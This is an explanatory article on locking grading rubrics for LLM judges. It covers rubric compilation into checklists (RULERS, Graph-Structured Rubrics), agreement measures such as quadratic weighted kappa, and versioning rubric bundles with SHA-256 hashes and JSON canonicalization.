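# Locked rubrics for LLM judges: compiling grading guidelines into fixed, hashed checklists

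## Rubrics, LLM judges and repeatable scores

A locked rubric is a set of grading guidelines converted into a checklist before grading starts and then reused unchanged for every text. The graders are usually LLM judges, which are large language models that score essays, summaries, chatbot answers and other text. An LLM judge works quickly and takes instructions in ordinary prose, but it may interpret the same instructions differently from one text to the next, or from one run to the next on the same text. Locking the rubric addresses this inconsistency but leaves some related problems unsolved.

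### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Teachers tend to use the word "rubric" for a document that lists criteria for judging a piece of work and describes what the work looks like at each score. They tend to call a plain list of yes-or-no questions a checklist. Writers on language models use "rubric" more loosely. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count any structured set of explicit criteria as a rubric, as long as the criteria are separate from one another and a grader can check each independently.

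With a holistic rubric, the grader gives the whole essay a single score. The rubric for ASAP 2.0, a public collection of student essays with human scores from 1 to 6, is holistic; its description of a 4 covers point of view, evidence, organization, language and mechanics together. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each trait separately. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide to assessment, gives thesis, analysis, organization, evidence and mechanics as typical traits; the final score is their sum, weighted if some traits matter more. If an essay has excellent evidence but very poor spelling, a holistic grader has to decide how much the spelling should lower the score, and has to do so again for each such essay. The weights in an analytic rubric fix this in advance.

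In the simplest arrangement, an LLM judge receives the rubric as part of its prompt. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement as a baseline in the January 2026 version of *RULERS*, a paper on locked rubrics. A single prompt gives the model a description of its role, the full rubric and the text to grade, and the model writes a brief rationale and then a whole-number score. It doesn't keep its interpretation of the rubric, so it has to interpret the rubric again for the next essay. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, object to the perception that a rubric is "just" a prompt. Someone has to choose the scales, the weights, how to combine answers and what to do when a criterion can't be assessed, and a bare prompt leaves most of those choices to the model.

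### One criterion, two readings

In the ASAP 2.0 rubric, the description of a 4 includes "adequate examples or source-based evidence", and the description of a 3 includes "inadequate evidence". Suppose a student quotes the source article twice and explains only one quotation. On one run, the judge takes "adequate" to refer to quantity, finds two relevant quotations and gives a 4. On another, it takes "adequate" to refer to how well the evidence supports the argument, finds that the unexplained quotation adds no support, and gives a 3. The scores differ because the rubric does not specify which meaning applies, not because either run missed something in the essay or misread the rubric.

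In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Adequate evidence" is ambiguous because it can refer to amount or quality. It is also vague, because even a grader who has settled on amount will find no exact number of quotations at which evidence becomes adequate. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model picking one meaning where several are legitimate, and so skipping the discussion in which people would normally settle the matter. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. A judge that must return a whole number has to pick one, but it may pick a different one next time, so its scores may not be repeatable.

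People also disagree over such gaps. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an example from the Thai bar examination. The marking regulation gives 0 or 1 to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to a correct conclusion with good reasoning, but it does not cover an answer that omits the decisive citation. On one such answer, one examiner gave 1 and two others gave 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six raters had seen the same fact (each LLM judge named the relevant section of the law in its justification), but they disagreed about which category it belonged in. Because the models' scores were so close, anyone who looked only at them would have thought the regulation was clear.

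### Repeatable, reproducible, auditable, valid

A score is repeatable if the same inputs produce it again: same text, same rubric, same judge, same settings. The January version of *RULERS* states this as a problem of minimizing variance:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\epsilon}\, f(x,\pi(R);\epsilon)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the judge, $x$ is a text, $R$ is the written rubric, $\pi(R)$ is the form in which the judge receives it, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the model's output. The aim is to find the form $\pi(R)$ that makes scores vary least between runs, on average across texts.

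Average scores can hide much of this variance. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbot answers to difficult prompts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning the judge unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes largely cancelled out and the total moved by about a point. That may be tolerable for ranking chatbots, but it is much less so for grading essays, where each student's score matters.

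*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, from the computing society ACM, uses "results reproduced" to mean that a different team obtained the results with the same experimental setup. (ACM swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replication in 2020, so older papers may use the words the other way round.) With an LLM judge, the setup includes the exact wording the judge received, so a methods section that names only the original rubric leaves out part of the setup.

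A score is auditable if an outsider can trace it to the rubric version, the judge's answers under it and the passages that support those answers. The judge's written explanation is weaker support for a score than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch describe such explanations as after-the-fact rationalizations that are useful to a human reviewer but can't replace one.

Validity, meaning that the score measures what the guidelines are meant to assess, is the hardest of the four to establish. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two tests for a judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and should change when a small edit alters that quality. They measure how often a judge passes each test and prove that a high pass rate on the first guarantees no minimum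 on the second. For example, a judge that returns the same verdict for everything scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

Seven real judges showed the same tendency. At settings that kept the first share at 0.90 or above, the first share averaged 0.945 and the second 0.319. The proof does not depend on the subject, but the second figure may not hold for essay grading, because these judges were assessing whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence.

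*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran a more direct test, in which a language model rewrote criteria to mean the opposite while the conversation and answer stayed the same. A judge applying the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but judges from two open model families, Gemma and LLaMA, did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand, but faulty rewrites would have to be very common to explain the whole shortfall. A judge whose verdicts depend this little on its rubric could still be highly repeatable, and locking the rubric would not make those verdicts more valid.

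### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a form of the weighted kappa that Jacob Cohen published in 1968. It compares two sets of ordered scores, corrects for agreement by chance and penalizes large disagreements most. The formula is

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{paired}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D_{\text{paired}}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,p_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{chance}}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,q_{ij}$$

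where $p_{ij}$ is the share of texts that got score $i$ from the first rater and $j$ from the second, and $q_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if the two raters' scores were unrelated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. $D_{\text{paired}}$ is the average squared difference between paired scores, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference when every score from one rater meets every score from the other.

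A human scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 4, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. The average expected by chance, taken over all sixteen pairings of a human score with a judge score, is 2, so QWK is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. If the judge gives the last essay a 1 instead, it still matches the human on three of the four essays, but the average squared difference rises to 2.25, the chance average rises to 2.5, and QWK falls to 0.10. A judge that gives all four essays a 3 has an average of 1.5 on both measures, so its QWK is 0 even if it gives the same scores on every run.

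The weighting matters because judges often miss by one step. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 chatbot conversations using six criteria, four of which had ordered scales. On those four, the judge matched the reference label exactly only 38–58% of the time but came within one step 85–93% of the time. For yes-or-no criteria, where all errors are the same size, they use plain kappa. Weighted and plain kappa can both compare a judge with human graders or one run of the judge with another. Comparing runs measures only repeatability, and "agreement" in a paper may refer to either comparison.

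### Where the variation comes from

Scores from an LLM judge can vary because the interpretation of a rubric phrase such as "adequate evidence" varies, or because the judge answers the same narrow question differently on different runs. Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove random choice from a model's output, does not fully prevent the second problem. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of Portuguese-language chats and graded one model's answers three times at temperature 0. The verdicts changed on enough yes-or-no items that they needed a filter for those items.

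The remaining source is the model behind the service, which a provider may update or withdraw and another team may not have. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits the effect of changing the model, across successive releases of one model family and different sizes of another. The choice of judge can alter a conclusion even when the criteria are identical. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three AI research tools against 931 criteria with two judges. Both judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) and not under Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

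Locking acts on the first source, the reading of the rubric. Someone decides once, before grading, what "adequate evidence" will mean, and the judge then applies the same questions to every text. In the revised version of *RULERS*, the checklist for ASAP 2.0 has one item on whether the essay uses relevant evidence from the source and another on whether it explains how the evidence supports the position. Each item still requires some interpretation, since the judge has to decide what counts as relevant. Narrower questions may also make the judge's answers more consistent, but that benefit comes from breaking up the rubric, so an unlocked checklist can provide it too.

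### From one overall score to checklists

The first step towards repeatable scores was to break the rubric into smaller parts. Two well-known methods from 2023 used rating scales. In MT-Bench, the judge gives a chatbot's answer one score from 1 to 10, and in G-Eval it rates dimensions such as coherence and fluency separately. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argued that such scales were themselves a cause of inconsistency, because a judge rating fluency from 1 to 5 has to decide what fluency includes and where each level begins. It replaced the ratings with yes-or-no questions, such as whether all the words in a sentence are spelled correctly. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

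Across 12 judge models, CheckEval raised average agreement between judges by 0.45. Agreement with people improved less consistently. On a set of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 under G-Eval to 0.50 under CheckEval with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 with GPT-4 Turbo. On a set of dialogues, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47 with Mistral-Small, a mid-sized model. These results support checklists more strongly for consistency between judges than for agreement with people.

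Other projects differed mainly in who wrote the questions. In TICK, also from 2024, a model generates a checklist from each instruction, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved. The survey by Chen and colleagues classes both as "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal proposition and the judge answers "whether" and not "how much". By March 2026, *AutoChecklist* (2026) had packaged ten configurations of such methods in one software framework.

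*Prosa* directly compares the older approach, a single overall score, with a list of yes-or-no items. Three judges from different companies ranked 16 chatbots. With a single score, the two judges that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 places. With yes-or-no items they agreed on 14, and after unstable and uninformative items were removed they agreed on all 16. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then froze the remaining items and released them so that later models could be given the same test.

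RULERS makes that kind of freezing an explicit step and applies it to existing human-written rubrics. It compiles the rubric into a rubric bundle, a structured file of traits, checklist items and rules about evidence, and records the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). An unmodified LLM judge then works through the bundle and backs its answers with quotations from the text, and a final calibration step maps the results onto the human scale. The January 2026 version of the paper and a later revision, titled *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, differ in mechanism, datasets and numbers. In the revision, Hong and colleagues concede that the locked bundle may well preserve any vagueness in the source rubric.

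## Turning a written rubric into traits and checklist items

RULERS compiles a rubric by giving the rubric's full text and score scale to a language model. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the RULERS paper, includes a simplified copy of the prompt that shows which decisions the user makes and which the model makes.

### The compiler's instructions

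The prompt tells the model that it is "a RUBRIC COMPILER, not a rubric author". The model must define exactly $K$ traits, which the user names in advance, and write exactly $J$ checklist items. Each item is answered 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clearly there. The items must cover every key concept in the official rubric, and each must be something a judge can decide and an auditor can check. The model may not invent a new scoring system. Its output is JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that software can read.

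The user sets the number of checklist items, regardless of what the rubric contains. The public code from Hong and colleagues, which follows the January version, asks for 15 items for ASAP 2.0, 12 for SummHF (a set of summaries with human ratings) and 18 for DREsS (essays by learners of English). They call these numbers placeholders and advise users to tune them on a validation set. In the revised version, every checklist has 20 items. Requiring an exact number can conflict with the requirement to cover the rubric. The model has to merge some ideas if the rubric contains forty, and split them or find more if it contains only eight.

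The choice of traits matters most for ASAP 2.0. The other rubrics in the revised paper already name their traits (for DREsS they are content, organization and language), but the ASAP 2.0 rubric is holistic, so someone has to divide it into traits. The revised paper uses claim and position, evidence and elaboration, organization and coherence, and language conventions. The public code uses content, evidence, organization and language. Insight into the topic fits more easily under "content" than under "claim and position", so this small difference could affect which items the model writes.

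The model may not follow all of these instructions. The prompt also asks for faithfulness to the rubric and bans inventing a new scoring system, but it does not expressly forbid adding a criterion. To see how often the compiler adds something, Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times with GPT-4o and counted the items that had no support in the source. ASAP 2.0 averaged 0.33 unsupported items out of 20 (standard deviation 0.58), or one across the three compilations. The other three rubrics had none. These counts are low, but they do not include ideas that the compiler left out.

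### The parts of the bundle

Hong and colleagues write the rubric bundle as

$$\mathcal{B} = (\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{E}, h)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of traits and $\mathcal{C}$ is the checklist. Each item in $\mathcal{C}$ belongs to one trait and carries a label for the kind of evidence it needs. $\mathcal{S}$ holds short descriptions of what a trait looks like at a given score. For the claim and position trait in the essay bundle, a 6 is a "clear, insightful, and consistent position", a 4 is an "adequate position with competent reasoning", and a 2 is a "vague or seriously limited position". $\mathcal{E}$ holds the evidence rules, which in the essay bundle require verbatim quotations and at least two pieces of evidence for each trait. The last part, $h$, is the hash that identifies the exact file.

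The checklist $\mathcal{C}$ and the score descriptions $\mathcal{S}$ both describe quality, but a trait's raw score comes only from the answers to its checklist items. The judge receives the whole bundle and can consult $\mathcal{S}$ while it works. A rubric idea that appears in $\mathcal{S}$ but has no item in $\mathcal{C}$ can therefore affect the raw score only by changing how the judge answers other items.

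### The ASAP 2.0 rubric as a checklist

ASAP 2.0 contains about 25,000 argumentative essays that US secondary students wrote in response to source texts. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) presents consistent scoring rubrics as one of the corpus's improvements over the original ASAP collection. The rubric tells raters to treat the steps between scores as equal.

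The rubric has six holistic descriptions, one for each score. Compilation collects the parts about evidence, for example, and turns them into a few questions that apply at every score level. Hong and colleagues print seven of the 20 items. Four of them appear below with the closest clauses in the rubric, and the number after each clause is the score it describes.

| Item | Closest rubric clauses | Added | Dropped |
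|---|---|---|---|
| C01: States a clear position responding to the prompt | "develops a point of view" (4); "vague position" (2) | The position must respond to the prompt | How well the essay develops the position |
| C09: Explains how the evidence supports the position | "adequate examples or source-based evidence" (4); "insufficient evidence" (2) | The student must explain the evidence | Whether there is enough evidence |
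| C16: Maintains an overall focused flow | "clearly focused", "smooth progression" (6) | Nothing obvious | The separation between focus and progression |
| C18: Controls grammar, spelling, and mechanics | "free of most errors" (6); "frequent language errors" (2) | A list of error types | Whether errors interfere with meaning |

Together, C09 and C07, the item on relevant evidence from the source, resolve the ambiguity in "adequate evidence". The student who quotes the source twice and explains only one quotation would presumably get a 2 on C07 and a 1 on C09. But the clauses that Hong and colleagues print do not require students to explain their evidence. Most teachers would probably want them to, but the requirement is the compiler's interpretation, and it now applies to every essay. None of the seven items covers the amount of evidence, so a single relevant quotation might earn full marks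 on C07.

C01 loses a distinction that raters need at the top of the scale. In the rubric, an essay scoring 6 develops its point of view "effectively and insightfully", a 5 develops it "effectively", and a 4 simply develops it. Essays at all three levels normally state a clear position, so C01 would give most of them a 2. The score description for a 6 still includes the word "insightful", and one of the 13 items that Hong and colleagues do not print may cover it.

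C18 compresses the rubric's six degrees of error, which run from "free of most errors" to "pervasive errors that interfere with meaning", into three answers. The judge has to decide where "controls" stops being clear and becomes partial, which is much like deciding where evidence becomes adequate. C18 also combines grammar, spelling and mechanics, so the judge has to weigh them against one another as a holistic grader would, though only within one item in 20.

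Checking the items before anyone locks the bundle could catch some of this. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing the rubrics that LLM judges use, has three models vote on five properties of each criterion. A criterion should measure a single behavior, have scoring conditions that don't contradict one another, and be assessable from the prompt, the response and any supplied context. Its conditions for high and low scores should be concrete, and it should be clear when it applies. C18 would probably fail on the first property, and C16 might too, since an essay can stay on its topic and still move awkwardly from one point to the next. But these checks assess each criterion by itself, so an item could pass all five and still require something that the original rubric never mentioned.

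### Four types of evidence

The January version of RULERS required the compiler to make every item auditable from verbatim evidence. That works well for an item such as C01, where the judge can quote the sentence in which the student takes a position, but badly for coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together. Hong and colleagues listed this as a limitation of that version. In the revision, the compiler assigns each item one of four evidence types, which determines what the judge must supply with its answer.

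| Type | Suitable questions | What the judge supplies | Average number of ASAP 2.0 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | Claims, examples, grammar errors | A quotation from one sentence | 6 |
| Passage | Organization, development of an argument | A paragraph-level passage with a supporting quotation | 7 |
| Whole-document diagnosis | Tone, creativity, overall flow | A short statement about the whole text, with supporting passages | 7 |
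| Weakly groundable | Subjective preference, implicit quality | An answer with lower confidence, or a flag for human review | 0 |

The averages come from the same three compilations as the count of unsupported items. On these averages, about a third of the checklist relies on whole-document diagnoses. For these items, the judge writes the main piece of evidence itself. Code can confirm that the supporting passages are in the essay, but not that they justify the diagnosis. Allowing this kind of evidence lets the checklist ask about overall flow, but makes checking weaker for those questions.

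The compiler assigns the types, and some of its assignments are debatable. C18 has the local-quote type. A quotation can show a spelling mistake, but an answer of 2 means that the student controls spelling throughout the essay, which no single quotation can show. C13 asks whether the essay puts its reasons in a coherent order, but its type calls for a paragraph-level passage. If a student gives each reason its own paragraph, as students often learn to do, no single paragraph shows the order.

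Hong and colleagues illustrate the weakly groundable type with C20, which asks whether the essay's overall readability is appropriate for the task. None of the three test compilations produced a weakly groundable item for ASAP 2.0, so the bundle they show presumably came from another run. The rubric clause closest to C20 concerns errors that interfere with meaning. Under the January rule, the compiler would have had to omit C20 or treat it as if a quotation could settle it. The new type allows the compiler to keep the item, and the judge's answer counts as less certain.

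### Compiling the rules that combine criteria

RULERS gives every item within a trait equal weight in the raw score. Many written rubrics contain more complicated rules, such as "an answer with unsafe advice can get at most a 2, however good the rest is". A checklist can include an item about unsafe advice, but averaging the items will not enforce the limit. If the rule stays in the prompt as prose, the judge has to apply it at the right point for every text.

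*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, August 2026) compiles such rules along with the criteria. Its compiler is also a language model, but it produces a small program in the form of a graph. Some nodes are criteria, which the judge answers, and the rest are operators, which ordinary code runs. A "transform" operator converts one kind of judgment into another, a "reduce" operator combines several judgments into one, and a "gate" operator applies a cap, mask or veto depending on a true-or-false flag. The connections between nodes set the order of the steps, and all paths lead to a single final node. A fixed rule, the readout, then converts the result into a score on the task's scale or a preference between two answers.

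Suppose a rubric scores answers on factual accuracy and completeness, and caps unsafe answers at 2. The judge gives an answer 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness, and flags it as unsafe. The graph averages the two scores to get 4, and then the gate lowers the result to 2. A flat average that treated safety as a third criterion, with a score of 1, would give 3. An auditor can replay the graph's calculation from the recorded judgments without calling the judge again.

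The graph is "typed", meaning that each node declares what kind of value it produces and each input declares what kind it accepts. This allows code to check the graph before use. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the compiler $C_\phi$ receives a specification $S$ (the task input, the rubric, any reference material and the output format) and a catalog $\Lambda$ of permitted parts, and produces a first program $P^{(0)}$. A validator $V$ then runs the following loop:

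$$(b^{(t)}, \delta^{(t)}) = V(P^{(t)}), \qquad P^{(t+1)} = C_\phi(S,\Lambda,P^{(t)},\delta^{(t)}) \;\text{ if } b^{(t)}=0$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the program is valid and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is a list of the faults. The validator checks for unreadable JSON, circular connections, missing inputs, wrong numbers of inputs, mismatched types and nodes with no path to the final node. If it finds a fault, it returns the program and the list to the compiler, which tries again. The system accepts the first valid program. If none is valid after a fixed number of repairs, it records a compilation failure.

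The validator cannot detect whether the graph matches the rubric's meaning. If the compiler caps unsafe answers at 4 when the rubric caps them at 2, every type still matches and the graph passes. It also passes if the compiler attaches the gate to the wrong flag, as long as that flag is true-or-false. Chen and colleagues do not screen for such mistakes manually and rely on agreement with reference scores to reveal them. This test is weak for rules that rarely apply. If only one answer in a hundred is unsafe, a wrong cap will hardly change the overall agreement.

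They tested the method on four sets of answers and summaries with reference scores from 1 to 5, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B as both compiler and judge. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each method matched the reference score exactly, averaged over six runs. The middle column gives the results when a simple weighted rule combines the same criterion-level judgments that went into the graph.

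| Dataset | Best of three earlier scoring methods | Weighted rule, same judgments | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.61 | 44.26 | 50.05 |
| HelpSteer2 | 38.97 | 40.49 | 43.75 |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.70 | 32.96 | 33.32 |
| BiGGen | 43.52 | 41.91 | 44.51 |

The gains over earlier methods are clear on the first two datasets and small on the last two, where they are about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 points). The comparison with the weighted rule is more informative because both columns use the same judge answers. The graph still gains 5.79, 3.26, 0.36 and 2.60 points. Some of this gain may come from the full method's own step for rounding results to whole scores, because the experiment does not separate the effect of that step from the effect of caps and gates. On HelpSteer2 and BiGGen, the weighted rule put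 slightly more texts within one point of the reference.

When choosing the better of two answers, the graph matched the human choice in 80.63% of pairs from MT-Bench and 83.62% from RubricBench, a benchmark that supplies a checklist for each prompt. The best earlier method reached 79.86% and 83.35%. CheckEval and TICK scored far lower, mainly because they often declared ties, which counted as errors. When they did choose, they matched the human choice more often than the graph did, in about 84% to 89% of cases.

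The result also depends on the judge, and fixed combination rules don't correct the judgments they combine. On HelpSteer2, the graph's lead over the strongest baseline shrank to 0.25 points with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With GLM-4.7, the graph fell behind, at 36.10% against 37.14%, though it placed more texts within one point of the reference.

### Keeping the answers away from the compiler

The compilers in the revised RULERS and in Graph-Structured Rubrics work without the texts that the judge will later grade. A compiler given those texts could write items that happened to fit some of them. Suppose three chatbots answer a question about returning a kettle and only one mentions keeping the receipt. The compiler might add an item about receipts, and that chatbot would gain a point for something that isn't in the rubric. Each score would also depend on the other answers in the batch, because adding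 a fourth could change the checklist and therefore the first three scores.

Showing the compiler human scores is a bigger danger, because the checklist could reproduce those scores without capturing the standard behind them. Its agreement with human graders would then be misleading. Chen and colleagues give the compiler neither the answers nor the human scores. The same model can still act as compiler and judge, because the two calls have different inputs.

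*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the opposite approach and includes the responses in the prompt that generates the rubric. This can help when the aim is to tell good responses from slightly better ones, since the model can see where they differ. The prompt limits the risk by forbidding criteria that answer the question directly or repeat any of the responses, but neither rule clearly excludes the item about receipts.

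Showing the compiler other texts is much less of a problem. The compilation prompt in the January version of RULERS had a place for a few examples, labeled "calibration anchors", but the revised prompt does not. Roy and colleagues build whole rubrics from examples. For each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a model extracts 5 to 15 criteria on which the preferred and rejected answers differ. Repeated grouping and rewriting then reduces the number of criteria. On one dataset, it fell from 3,151 to 711, of which 20 made the final rubric. They then test the rubric on 3,000 separate pairs.

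### One bundle for the task or one for each prompt

The revised RULERS paper rules out rewriting the rubric for each text. One bundle serves all 7,421 essays in the ASAP 2.0 test set, across different topics, so its items have to be general. Item C07 can check for evidence relevant to the claim, but not for the particular facts that a good essay about a given article should mention.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has a similar requirement in a prompt for judging whether AI-written answers and summaries are faithful to their sources. The model must write exactly ten yes-or-no checks that apply to any item, without referring to specific content. It must list them in order of importance, so that the first three or six can serve as shorter checklists. An answer passes only if every check gets a "yes", so a sound answer can fail because of one overly strict check.

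Other projects write a checklist for each prompt. *RubricBench* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list everything a user instruction requires, such as a length limit or a question that needs an answer. ResearcherBench, the source of the 931 criteria on which Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges, has 65 research questions with an average of 14.3 criteria each. Such items can name specific facts, which leaves the judge less to interpret. They also take more work to review. A teacher can read 20 items in a few minutes, but few people could check all 931 across the 65 questions.

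A checklist written for one prompt can still be locked if many people answer that prompt. RiceChem contains 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, about 300 per question, and each question has six to eight yes-or-no criteria. All answers to a question are graded on the same criteria, so their scores are comparable. Scores on different questions are harder to compare because the criteria differ.

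Graph-Structured Rubrics compiles a new graph for every case, even when the rubric is the same. In the MT-Bench test, all 2,575 pairs shared one rubric, so the compiler processed it 2,575 times in each run. Each graph is fixed before the judge sees the two answers, and both answers go through the same graph. The next pair may get a different graph, because a language model can compile the same rubric differently each time. The graphs are not locked like a RULERS bundle, which is a single file used for every text. Chen and colleagues therefore treat scores as comparable only within the same program and task settings.

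A shared bundle also has a weakness. Roy and colleagues point out that a flaw in a reusable rubric can spread through a whole benchmark or training run. If C09 requires more explanation than the original rubric intended, it does so for every essay in the set, but there is only one item to find and correct.

### Human and model authors

In RULERS, people write the rubric and a model writes the items. In ResearcherBench, experienced AI researchers write the items too. This avoids mistakes in translation, because the people who know what matters write the judge's questions. But it takes more labor, and it doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply the items as the researchers meant them. On RiceChem's criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of decisions without examples and 80.7% with five. Even with examples, it disagreed with the graders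 on roughly one decision in five, although the questions were narrow and specific to one exam question.

Models can write checklist items cheaply, but the method matters considerably. Roy and colleagues compared six automatic methods for producing reusable rubrics, including their own, and none was best on every measure. AgentEval, which starts from a task description, gave the highest agreement between judges. Auto-Rubric, which starts from human preferences, was the most resistant to answers that met a criterion's wording but violated its purpose. Because all six methods are automatic, the comparison does not show how hand-written items would have done.

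## Hashing and versioning the rubric bundle

Scores are comparable only if the judge used the same rubric bundle to produce them. The bundle can change when someone corrects a typo in item C09, a program reorders the JSON while saving it, or a colleague copies an old version into the wrong folder. Code can detect these changes before grading starts by checking the bundle's hash.

### From bundle to digest

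A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The usual choice is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines in its Secure Hash Standard, FIPS 180-4. Its digests are 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single letter gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. Two files can share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but SHA-256 is designed to make finding such a pair impractical.

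To lock a bundle, code writes it out in one standard form, computes the digest of the resulting bytes, and stores both the file and the digest. Before each later run, code loads the file, computes the digest again and stops if the two don't match. In outline:

```
def digest(bundle):
    body = every field of the bundle except "bundle_hash"
    return SHA256(canonical(body))

bundle = load("essay_rubric_v1.json")
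if digest(bundle) != expected:
    stop("The rubric bundle has changed.")
```

The function skips the `bundle_hash` field because writing a digest there changes the file, so a digest that covered the field would be wrong as soon as code stored it. Anyone who checks the bundle later has to leave out the same field. In the revised version of RULERS, Hong and colleagues show a bundle with a `bundle_hash` field next to its version label.

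The `expected` value should come from outside the bundle, such as from the published paper or the run's settings file. Comparing the bundle with its own `bundle_hash` field will catch accidental damage, but someone who rewrites an item can also recompute the field, and the altered file will pass.

Publishing the bundle matters as much as publishing its digest, because nobody can reconstruct the checklist from the 64-character digest. Researchers who have only the digest can check a copy of the bundle if they obtain one, but they can't grade with the digest alone.

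### Why the bundle needs a canonical form

JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. A program reads `{"id": "C07", "scale": 2}` and `{"scale":2,"id":"C07"}` identically, but their bytes differ, and so do their digests. Hashing the raw file avoids this problem only if nobody saves the file again. If someone opens the bundle in an editor that tidies the spacing, or stores it in a database that returns the fields in another order, the check fails even though the rubric is the same. People who see enough false alarms tend to switch the check off.

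The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing any given piece of data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines one for JSON. The document is informational, not an internet standard. JCS removes the spaces between elements, writes numbers and special characters in one fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. It also sorts the named fields of every object, including nested ones, but keeps the order of lists. The table shows how this affects some likely changes to a bundle.

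| Change to the bundle | Digest after JCS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds line breaks to make the file readable | Same | JCS removes them |
| A program writes an item's `criterion` before its `id` | Same | JCS sorts named fields |
| A weight of 1.5 becomes 1.50 | Same | Numbers have one fixed format |
| C09 moves ahead of C07 in the checklist | Different | JCS keeps list order |
| The "é" in "Avoids clichés" becomes a plain "e" plus a separate accent character | Different | JCS leaves Unicode text as it is |
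| "Relevant" becomes "pertinent" in C07 | Different | The text has changed |

The row about "clichés" describes a change that is invisible on screen. Unicode normalization merges such variants, but Rundgren and colleagues deliberately leave it out and require every program involved to preserve the text exactly. A team that wants the variants to count as equal has to normalize the text before locking the bundle.

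The criterion in the last row means nearly the same as before, but the digest changes as completely as it would if someone had reversed the meaning. A mismatch is a reason for the team to compare the two files, but it doesn't show how much the scores might change.

Sorting the fields can change the order of the score descriptions. The essay bundle in the revised RULERS paper lists them from the highest score to the lowest (6, 4, 2), but these numbers are field names, so JCS reorders them as 2, 4, 6. On a scale that goes up to 10, it would put "10" before "2", because it sorts the names as text. The digest is still correct, but if code pastes the original file into the prompt, two files with the same digest could give the judge its score descriptions in opposite orders. This could affect scores, since Hong and colleagues describe sensitivity to input order as a known bias of language models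 in the January paper. Building the prompt from the canonical version removes this difference.

Both teams also have to use the same canonical form. Python's standard JSON library can sort fields and remove spaces, but its output can still differ from that of JCS. Python writes the number 1.0 as `1.0`, whereas JCS writes it as `1`. By default, Python also replaces "é" with an escape code, whereas JCS leaves it unchanged. A bundle that contains either will get one digest from the Python library's output and another from a JCS program's.

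### Version labels

A bundle usually also carries a version label, because people need a name they can say aloud. The revised RULERS bundle uses "v1". Drupal's documentation page *Rubrics and deterministic checks* describes a rubric as a named, versioned bundle of checks that many questions can share. Each rubric has a permanent identifier, such as `support_tone`, and a semantic version number, which normally has three parts (2.1.0, for example) to distinguish major changes from minor ones.

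If someone edits a file and forgets to change the label "v1", two different checklists will have the same name, but their digests will differ. A digest doesn't show which of two bundles is newer or whether one replaced the other, though, and few people would notice a wrong character in the middle of it. A results table can give the label and the first eight or so characters of the digest, as long as the full digest is available for checking.

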